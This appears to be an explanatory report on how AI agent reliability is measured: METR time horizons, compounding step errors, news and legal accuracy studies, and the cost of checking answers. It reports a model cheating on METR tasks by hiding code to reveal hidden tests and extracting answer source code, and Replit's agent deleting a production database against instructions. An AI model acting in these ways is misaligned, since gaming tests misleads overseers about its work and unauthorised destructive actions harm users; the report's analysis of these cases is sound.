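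The more important objection is that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable, so there is no need to measure reliability separately. An agent that always succeeds is consistent, and it can truthfully state 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at perfect accuracy but consider it irrelevant in practice, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder tests as the models improve. They argue that two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter. One may fail on a known set of tasks, so a company can fix those failures or avoid those tasks, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

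Their own results support the last point. Two agents in the GAIA table have almost the same accuracy, 33.2% and 34.4%. One keeps all of its accuracy when the instructions are reworded and when tools fail, while the other keeps 73% of its accuracy with reworded instructions and 62% with failing tools.

The argument from harder tests is weaker for routine work, because a company's refund requests don't become more difficult when researchers write a new benchmark. If agents keep improving on the same requests, their success rate can get so close to 100% that their results have to become more consistent too. Two attempts at the same task can have different outcomes up to 32% of the time when the average success rate is 80%, but at most 2% of the time when it is 99%, however the failures are spread across tasks. The objection may therefore turn out to be right about consistency for this work well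 before accuracy is perfect.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that an agent does well on the other dimensions of reliability. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time may be no better than chance at recognising its failures, and its accuracy doesn't limit how much harm they do. Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit's programming assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Another thousand successful tasks would have raised the assistant's average success rate without undoing the deletion.

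## Measuring how reliability falls as tasks get longer

An agent can change a flight booking in a few steps, but much of the work companies would like to delegate, such as building software, takes hundreds. A mistake at any step can spoil the result. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and the agent never repairs a mistake, it gets all n steps right with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps and a 13% chance of completing 200.

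The same reasoning gives the number of steps an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s, which is ln(s)/ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests make progress look slower than it is. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a percentage point to a single-step score, but it lets an agent finish tasks ten times as long. If Karpathy is right that each nine takes the same amount of work, then each time that work is done, the length multiplies by ten.

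### Mistakes that agents repair and mistakes that spread

The formula underestimates the success rate of agents that notice and fix their mistakes. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step repairs 90% of its mistakes, its effective accuracy is 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, attributes the growth in the length of tasks models can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

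The formula overestimates reliability if one mistake makes the next more likely. To test whether this happens, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A step counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

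Nearly all the models tested got the first step right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have had an 86% chance, so its later steps must have been less accurate than its first.

The decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. With a fully correct history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, and larger models were no less prone to this than smaller ones. The likely reason is that training teaches a model to continue the pattern of a text, even when that pattern is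 wrong sums.

With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were no less accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues then gave the leading models of 2025 many words at once to find the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column assumes a constant error rate.

| Model | Longest list | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
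| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would differ by less than 0.2 percentage points on a test of single additions, too little to notice, but they differ by a factor of 18 on long lists. This is good evidence that small gains per step can matter a lot, but the task is artificial. A real agent chooses among many actions, can often undo a mistake, and would use a calculator for a long sum. Sinha and colleagues say success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, though they also found that mistakes led to further mistakes on more realistic agent tests, including GAIA.

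### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, since real tasks aren't divided into equal steps. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no usable times, it relies mainly on expert estimates. An agent then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

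METR fits a curve to the results in which the chance of success at a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1 and a smaller fraction if the curve is flatter.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance of success on any one of them may be higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

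| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 h 59 min | |
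| Claude Mythos Preview (evaluated March 2026) | at least 16 hours | |

The first five rows come from a table METR published in January 2026, before it found that a penalty in its fitting program had made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty on March 3 lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons. The last two rows date from after the correction.

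Even a 20% error is small compared with the growth from minutes to hours, but it does affect estimates of how fast the horizon is growing. In the January figures, the 50% horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks also affects these estimates. When METR moved from its original suite of 170 tasks to the new one, its horizon estimate for GPT-4 fell by 35% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made progress since 2023 look faster even though the models were the same.

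Estimates at the top of the range are the least certain. Only 31 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. None takes longer than 30 hours. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon in March 2026 without the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell from 12 hours to just over 7. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, so the figure for Mythos Preview is best read as a lower bound.

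METR had already described the suite as nearly saturated in its progress report for February 2026. In September, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks related to AI research. On November 20, it published a larger update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

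### Ord's constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. The chance of success then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, like radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one-day tasks succeeds a quarter of the time on two-day tasks.

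The model has only one parameter, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. If the 50% horizon doubles every seven months, as it did in the data available to Ord, the 80% horizon would reach a given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about four years after.

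METR's published pairs of horizons can be used to test this. METR tested the first three models below on its original suite and the last two on the newer one. The 80% horizon for GPT-5 is METR's figure as quoted in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), and the one for Opus 4.6 is calculated from METR's March analysis.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
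|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 52 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | about 3 h | at most 0.19 |

The prediction was close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but much too high for Opus 4.5. It implied that Opus 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half, but on METR's curve its success rate falls to 80% at under half an hour. Newer agents fail on short tasks more often than their long 50% horizons suggest.

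One possible reason is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which gives the chance of success as e^(−(t/λ)^κ). The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is below 1. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For the people METR had timed, it was 0.37. A κ of 0.6 predicts a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons, which is closer to the measured ratios. In February 2026, Ord accepted that the failure rate falls and dropped the constant-rate assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

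He may have conceded too much. As Ord noted in 2025, a mixture of tasks of different difficulty can look like a falling failure rate even if the rate is constant within every task. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. The 50% horizon is then 4.9 hours and the 80% horizon 43 minutes, a ratio of 0.15. The hard tasks bring the 80% horizon down because the agent often fails them even when they are short. At five hours, nearly all the successes are on easy tasks, which the agent rarely fails, so the success rate falls slowly from there.

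Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a METR curve can always come from such a mixture if its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon or less. That covers every model in the table after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Repeated attempts at the same tasks might settle the question, but better measurements of the curve wouldn't. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, so the 50% horizon for two successes should be half the ordinary one. It would be shorter than half if the failure rate falls during a task, and longer if the rate rises.

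For the five frontier models in METR's older data, Zhao found that it was longer than half, which suggests the opposite of Hamilton's result. The finding depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and on the newer suite it changes with how METR obtained the human times. It could also simply reflect that human time is a rough measure of how hard a task is for a model. The low ratios therefore show that no single failure rate applies to all tasks, but they don't establish whether agents become more reliable as they work.

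METR's method also accounts for some of the misfit. Its curve implies that a strong model almost never fails a very short task, so even a few such failures flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. To measure the effect, METR counted Opus 4.6 as succeeding on every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9. Errors in the estimated task lengths also lower the 80% horizon. METR's rough correction for them would raise Opus 4.6's ratio from 0.10 to 0.17.

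### Whether the 80% horizon has kept up

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. METR still describes the two trends as very similar. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months, or about 128 days. That is longer than the 89 days METR gave for the 50% horizon since 2024 but almost the same as the 131 days it gave since 2023, so whether the 80% horizon has grown more slowly depends on the starting date.

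The 80% horizon has grown unevenly from model to model. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, nine months later, it grew from 15 minutes to 27, while the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold. In late 2025 there was good reason to think that models were attempting longer tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. By Mythos Preview, roughly 13 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, growth in the 80% horizon had mostly caught up, at about twelvefold compared with at least sixteenfold for the 50% horizon. Part of this late jump probably comes from the new suite and the March correction, which raised the 80% horizon.

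These comparisons also assume that METR can measure the slope of each model's curve, and it may not have enough tasks to do so. In its March analysis, a version with one slope for all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. With a common slope, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is the same for every model (about 0.19, based on METR's results for Opus 4.6), so the two horizons must grow at the same rate. On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon has probably grown about as fast as the 50% horizon, or slightly slower. There is little support for the stronger claim that only the 50% horizon has improved.

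The writer Ramez Naam argues that METR measures the wrong tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), he compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on how its models perform on the company's own research work. He writes that the length of task the models could handle there at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. He attributes this to a selection effect, because a benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

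METR's own findings support him on the level of reliability. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people graded the work as a whole than when it was checked automatically. Horizons also vary widely by type of work. In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors wrote in a METR note that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

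Naam's evidence about the rate of growth is weaker. At the doubling times above, METR's trend implies growth of about two to two and a half times in four months, so he has found a shortfall of roughly one doubling over a short period. He also compares real work with extrapolations, since METR's suite could no longer measure the best models by then. OpenAI's staff may also give a better model harder work, which would hold down its success rate. For deciding whether to delegate real research, OpenAI's data still deserves more weight than METR's horizons, because its tasks are closer to the ones people would hand over.

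### Why there is no 99% horizon

Many jobs need a success rate well above 80%, but METR publishes no horizons for rates that high. In its January note, METR estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than its whole suite now contains. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty, because if 2% were impossible, every model's 99% horizon would be zero. Judging by the SWE-bench audits, that standard looks very hard to meet.

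Extrapolating the 99% horizon from the 50% horizon doesn't work either, because the result depends almost entirely on the chosen curve. For Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6 implies 15 seconds. Ord reports that the Weibull curve typically gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does. Yet Hamilton found that those two curves fit the data about equally well, with each fitting better for seven models. They nearly coincide between success rates of 20% and 80%, where the data are most informative.

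A horizon may not exist at high enough success rates. METR cites research suggesting that people fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. A person who fails that often would have no 99.9% horizon, however short the task. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as those at 50% and 80%. That is plausible if newer models fail less often on tasks of every length, but not if a small share of failures is unrelated to length, as the scattered failures on easy tasks suggest.

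### When an agent cheats

Some agents pass a task without doing it. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. While evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

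| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models.

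METR's usual rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, is the best of the three for judging reliability, because a program that merely passes the tests is not the working program the user asked for. The rule may understate capability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks if it had found no way to cheat. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval for that method is so wide.

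Even the lowest figure depends on METR catching the cheating, because an undetected exploit counts as a success. METR also thinks the wording of the prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in other settings. A user who checks an agent's work only with automatic tests can also mistake an exploit for a success, and doesn't have METR's reviewers to look at suspicious runs.

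## Counting errors in real use

When a user misses an error, someone else may find it later. For example, a judge may look up a cited precedent and find that it doesn't exist, or a journalist may read a chatbot's false account of her own article. These errors come from requests that people really make, but the number found this way can rise even while every test result improves.

One reason is that more people are using the models. Suppose a model gets a million requests in one year and its successor gets four million the next.

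| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Error rate | 4% | 2% |
| Wrong answers | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Share of wrong answers that users catch | 75% | 50% |
| Wrong answers that get through | 10,000 | 40,000 |

Use grows fourfold while the error rate halves, so the number of wrong answers doubles. Users also check less, so four times as many wrong answers get through as before. A newspaper that counted incidents would report a fast-growing problem, and the people who handle those incidents would agree. But the chance that an error gets through on any single request is 1% in both years.

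Real growth can be slower than this. The share of Reuters Institute survey respondents who used chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10%, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. If each user asked as many questions as before, a drop of more than 30% in the error rate would reduce the total number of errors.

People may also give a better model harder work. Suppose an older model gets 5% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones wrong, and a newer model halves both rates. If 10% of the older model's requests are hard, its overall error rate is 8.5%. If users trust the newer model more and 40% of its requests are hard, its overall error rate is 9.5%. Users then see more failures per request from the newer model, even though it makes half as many errors on each kind of work.

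Everyday questions also differ from those on most benchmarks. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested models with more than 22,000 prompts like the questions people might ask about public services, and compared the answers with official sources. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that many answers were correct but that quality varied, particularly on specialised or less common questions. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. A model that does well on average can therefore still be unreliable for someone with an unusual question. Llama 3.1 8B is small, and the other models named in the article were mostly cheap or old, so the test doesn't show how the best models of 2026 would do.

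### News answers in 2025

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists compared chatbots' answers about the news with their own reporting. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published the study, and 22 organisations from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. In May and June 2025, they put 30 questions drawn from their audiences' real searches to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

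At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers, but many of those answers contained no serious factual error. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included missing sources and sources that didn't support the answer's claims. Fewer answers, 20%, had a significant accuracy problem, meaning a false statement or misquotation that could materially mislead a reader.

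Gemini raised the overall figure. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers, while the other three assistants averaged about 34%. Nearly all of the difference came from sourcing. But leaving quotations aside, the published counts show serious factual errors in fewer of Gemini's answers (14%) than ChatGPT's (20%).

Many of the errors involved out-of-date information. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current Pope in at least one answer, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer also included the date of his death. Apart from sourcing, journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Benchmarks with a fixed answer key tend to leave out questions like the one about the death toll, because the right answer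 keeps changing.

The test also differed from ordinary use. Some broadcasters lifted the technical blocks that normally keep assistants away from their articles, which should have helped the assistants. But each prompt also asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which may have caused some of the sourcing problems. For example, ChatGPT supported its claim about the Pope with a link to the Wikipedia page about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster named in the prompt.

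### Comparing the two BBC rounds

The BBC had run a smaller test of the same four assistants six months earlier. Digital Content Next's *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news* (2025) describes that first round, in which BBC journalists rated answers to 100 questions on seven criteria. The international result of 45% isn't directly comparable with the first round's results, but EBU and BBC also compare the BBC's own answers from both rounds.

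| BBC answers with significant problems | December 2024 (362 answers) | May–June 2025 (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Of any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% |
| Confusing opinion with fact | 12% | 3% |

If the answers were independent, the 14-point fall in the first row would be more than three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The fall in accuracy problems is only about 1.6 times its standard error and could be due to chance.

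The changes in method affect the comparison in opposite directions. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which probably made the later results worse. But coordinating 22 organisations meant choosing the questions further in advance, so the second round included fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times and its accuracy didn't improve, while Gemini's rate of significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%. The assistants probably improved overall, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

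Their refusals also fell, from 3% of questions in the first round to 0.5% in the second. The EBU and BBC cite a similar finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. In its tests, the share of questions that chatbots didn't answer fell from 31% to zero in the year to August 2025, and NewsGuard blamed this for a rise in false answers.

### News tests since then

By the time the international results appeared in October 2025, the free version of ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5. The EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025), but in July 2026 *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) still cited the 45% figure. The closest thing to a repeat is a Polish replication that the readership research body Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa presented in January 2026. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza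 wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that its results were similar to those in other countries. This supports the claim that the problem isn't specific to one language, but it doesn't show whether the error rate has changed over time.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has started a series that could eventually provide one, beginning with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Full Fact's researchers asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the chatbots usually answered correctly and resisted well-established false claims, but that their answers to the same question could change from day to day. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models said 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The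 correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship.

Some of the mistakes resembled those of 2025. On September 15, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini made a subtler mistake when asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of the year. It subtracted the July arrivals from the total through August 1, so its answer included the arrivals on August 1. The subtraction was correct, so a reader would have had to check which dates the figures covered to notice the error.

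Forum AI, a startup that evaluates models, published higher error rates for election questions. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of the answers from four chatbots in May 2026 contained at least one factual error. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors* reports a rate of nearly 40% in a later test of eight chatbots. Forum AI had doubled the number of chatbots, so the rise doesn't show that the chatbots got worse.

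The 20% with accuracy problems in the broadcasters' study is much lower than these figures, but it excludes minor errors. Including them raises it to about 48%, which is higher than Forum AI's figure, even without counting misquotations. The studies asked different questions and used different graders, with Forum AI using its own AI model and the broadcasters using journalists, so the comparison doesn't support any conclusion about progress.

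### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions in cases where someone relied on false material from an AI tool, usually a citation of a case that doesn't exist. Charlotin lists a French article from July 1, 2025, whose headline puts the database at 160 cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gives 712, and *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, an October 2026 post on the blog of the company Vaquill, gives 1,545.

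| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2025 | 160 | |
| December 29, 2025 | 712 | 3.0 |
| June 4, 2026 | 1,545 | 5.3 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total grew nearly fourteenfold in 15 months. In the Bloomberg article, the policy researcher Riana Pfefferkorn described the problem as "metastasizing in size". That was a fair description of 2025, but in 2026 the database has grown at a roughly constant pace. If lawyers' use of AI kept rising over those months, the number of cases per use fell, but the database doesn't record how much lawyers use AI.

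In a statement reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin says he doesn't track every fake citation or every use of AI in court filings, so nobody can calculate an error rate from his count of 2,184 cases. Those cases would be about 1% of the filings that used AI if there were 200,000 such filings, but about 0.01% if there were 20 million.

The count also can't show whether newer models invent fewer cases. A filing enters the database only if a model invents something in it, the person filing it doesn't check, the opponent or the judge notices, the court mentions the invention in a decision, and Charlotin finds the decision. A change at any of these stages changes the count. Judges who have read about the problem probably look up more citations than they used to, which would raise the count even if the filings were no worse.

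Many entries also don't identify the model. In a California case from May 2026, a lawyer's filing contained one invented precedent and the court imposed a $1,000 penalty. Charlotin could record the AI tool only as "Implied". A court's decision may come months after the filing, so some entries from 2026 could involve models from 2025.

The database is better evidence of how carefully people check a model's output than of how reliable the models are. A lawyer can usually expose an invented case with a single search, so each entry of this kind means that somebody didn't check. Experiments with newer models suggest that entirely invented sources have become rarer when the model can search. If that is also true of the tools lawyers use, the database must be growing mainly because of wider use and better detection.

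### Complete answers in legal research

Specialised legal tools search a collection of real cases before they answer. Vendors had marketed some of these tools as free of hallucinations, until researchers at Stanford found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) attributes the finding to a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues. The result is now mostly of historical interest, but lawyers still cite it because it showed that tools with access to real cases can still make false statements about them.

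*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for newer models. Practising American lawyers wrote 413 research questions around new sets of facts. Each question has a reference answer and a list of yes-or-no criteria, 9.4 on average, that a correct answer must meet. The model works as an agent that can search the web and a case-law database and read full court opinions. Its answer passes only if it meets every criterion and every link it cites is valid. The paper also reports a partial-credit score that gives more weight to the most important criteria.

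| | Fully correct | Partial credit | Fully correct without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% |

All 13 models in the study date from February to June 2026, so the results don't cover the newest ones. The gap between the first two columns still shows how much depends on the user's needs. A draft that earns 85% of the credit may be useful to a lawyer who plans to check and extend it, but more than half the time it would be wrong to send the answer to a client without further work.

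Requiring an answer to meet every criterion works much like requiring several successes in a row. If Opus 4.8 had an independent 85.4% chance of meeting each of nine criteria, it would meet all nine only about 24% of the time. It did considerably better, so its omissions must be concentrated in certain answers. The omissions were often serious. In about 41% of all failures, the answer missed at least one of the highest-weighted criteria, and many other failed answers left out a required statute or controlling case.

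Tools raised the share of fully correct answers by an average of 22.5 points. But on HalluHard's legal questions, web search hadn't lowered GPT-5.2 Thinking's hallucination rate. Part of the difference may come from the case-law database, which gives agents the text of the opinions they cite. More searching didn't guarantee better answers. Opus 4.8 took the fewest turns, about 12 per question, while Kimi K2.6 took nearly 100 and got 15.5% of the questions fully right.

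A model had graded these answers, so Drozdov and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of three lawyers on 45 answers. The grader agreed 86.7% of the time with the majority of the lawyers on whether an answer was fully correct. The lawyers agreed with each other 87.9% of the time, so no model could be expected to satisfy all of them. Drozdov and colleagues ran each question only once, so the results don't show how often an agent would succeed if a lawyer asked the same question again.

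The Stanford test found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers, while 57% of the best model's answers failed in Legal Research Bench. This difference doesn't show that legal AI has become worse, because an answer in Legal Research Bench can fail for omitting one relevant statute, even if everything in it is true.

Lawyers in other countries may face larger problems. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access. The best model got 90.5% of multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness on free-text answers. About half of the legal rules that the models cited were correct. The rest were the wrong rule for the question or didn't exist.

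### Rare failures with severe consequences

In 2025, Replit's programming agent deleted a production database (the live data that a working service depends on). In an error rate, this would have counted as one failure, the same as a misspelt name. An average can therefore hide such a disaster. In a hypothetical case, an ordinary failure might cost $20 to fix and a deleted database $100,000.

| In 10,000 tasks | Older agent | Newer agent |
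|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures | 500 | 99 |
| Deleted databases | 0 | 1 |
| Error rate | 5% | 1% |
| Average loss per task | $1.00 | $10.20 |

The newer agent fails one fifth as often but causes its users ten times as much loss. The deletion changes the error rate by a hundredth of a percentage point, far less than the margin of error on any benchmark.

Tests are also too small to find failures this rare. If an agent completes n tasks without a disaster, a tester can be 95% confident only that the disaster rate is below about 3/n. Princeton seems to have recorded 78 airline conversations for each agent, which could rule out only rates above about 4%, even if none ended in disaster. Showing that an agent deletes a database in fewer than one task in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tasks without a deletion. Agents in real use easily complete that many tasks, but companies rarely publish the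 number, so outsiders who hear about a disaster can't calculate the rate.

More capable agents still have this problem. Developers disclosed several cases in 2026 in which their agents took serious unauthorised actions. Even if a company can't measure the risk, it can limit the damage by keeping backups and not giving the agent permission to delete live data.

Plain wrong answers vary in severity too. UA.News describes two mistakes from Forum AI's second election test. Claude confused a North Carolina congressman with someone else and called him a former school superintendent. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave November 3 as the deadline to apply for a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, when the real deadline was a week earlier. Each answer counts once in the 40%, but only the wrong deadline could keep someone from voting.

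### The cost of checking

An inexpensive answer can take a long time to check. In Legal Research Bench, Opus 4.8 cited an average of 8.6 sources per answer and cost about $3 per question. If a lawyer needs five minutes per source to confirm that it supports the claim, checking an average answer takes 43 minutes, whether or not it contains a mistake.

As errors become rarer, each one therefore costs more to find. With an error rate of 20% and checks that take ten minutes and never miss anything, a user finds an error for every 50 minutes of checking. With an error rate of 1%, it takes nearly 17 hours. In general, a check is worth making if

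p × q × L > c,

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, q the chance that the check finds the error, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the cost of the check. If q is 1, checking pays at a 20% error rate when the loss is more than 5 times the cost of the check, and at a 1% error rate when it is more than 100 times the cost. Checking less as models improve is therefore reasonable for draft emails and careless for court filings, where a missed error can end in a penalty and a public ruling.

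Surveys suggest that many people rarely open the sources. The Decoder reports that 44% of people who use chatbots for news trust the results, and that 4% of respondents always or often click through to original sources. The 4% appears to be a share of everyone surveyed, most of whom don't use chatbots for news, so the share among users could be much higher. If only a tenth of respondents use chatbots for news, it could be as high as 40%. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

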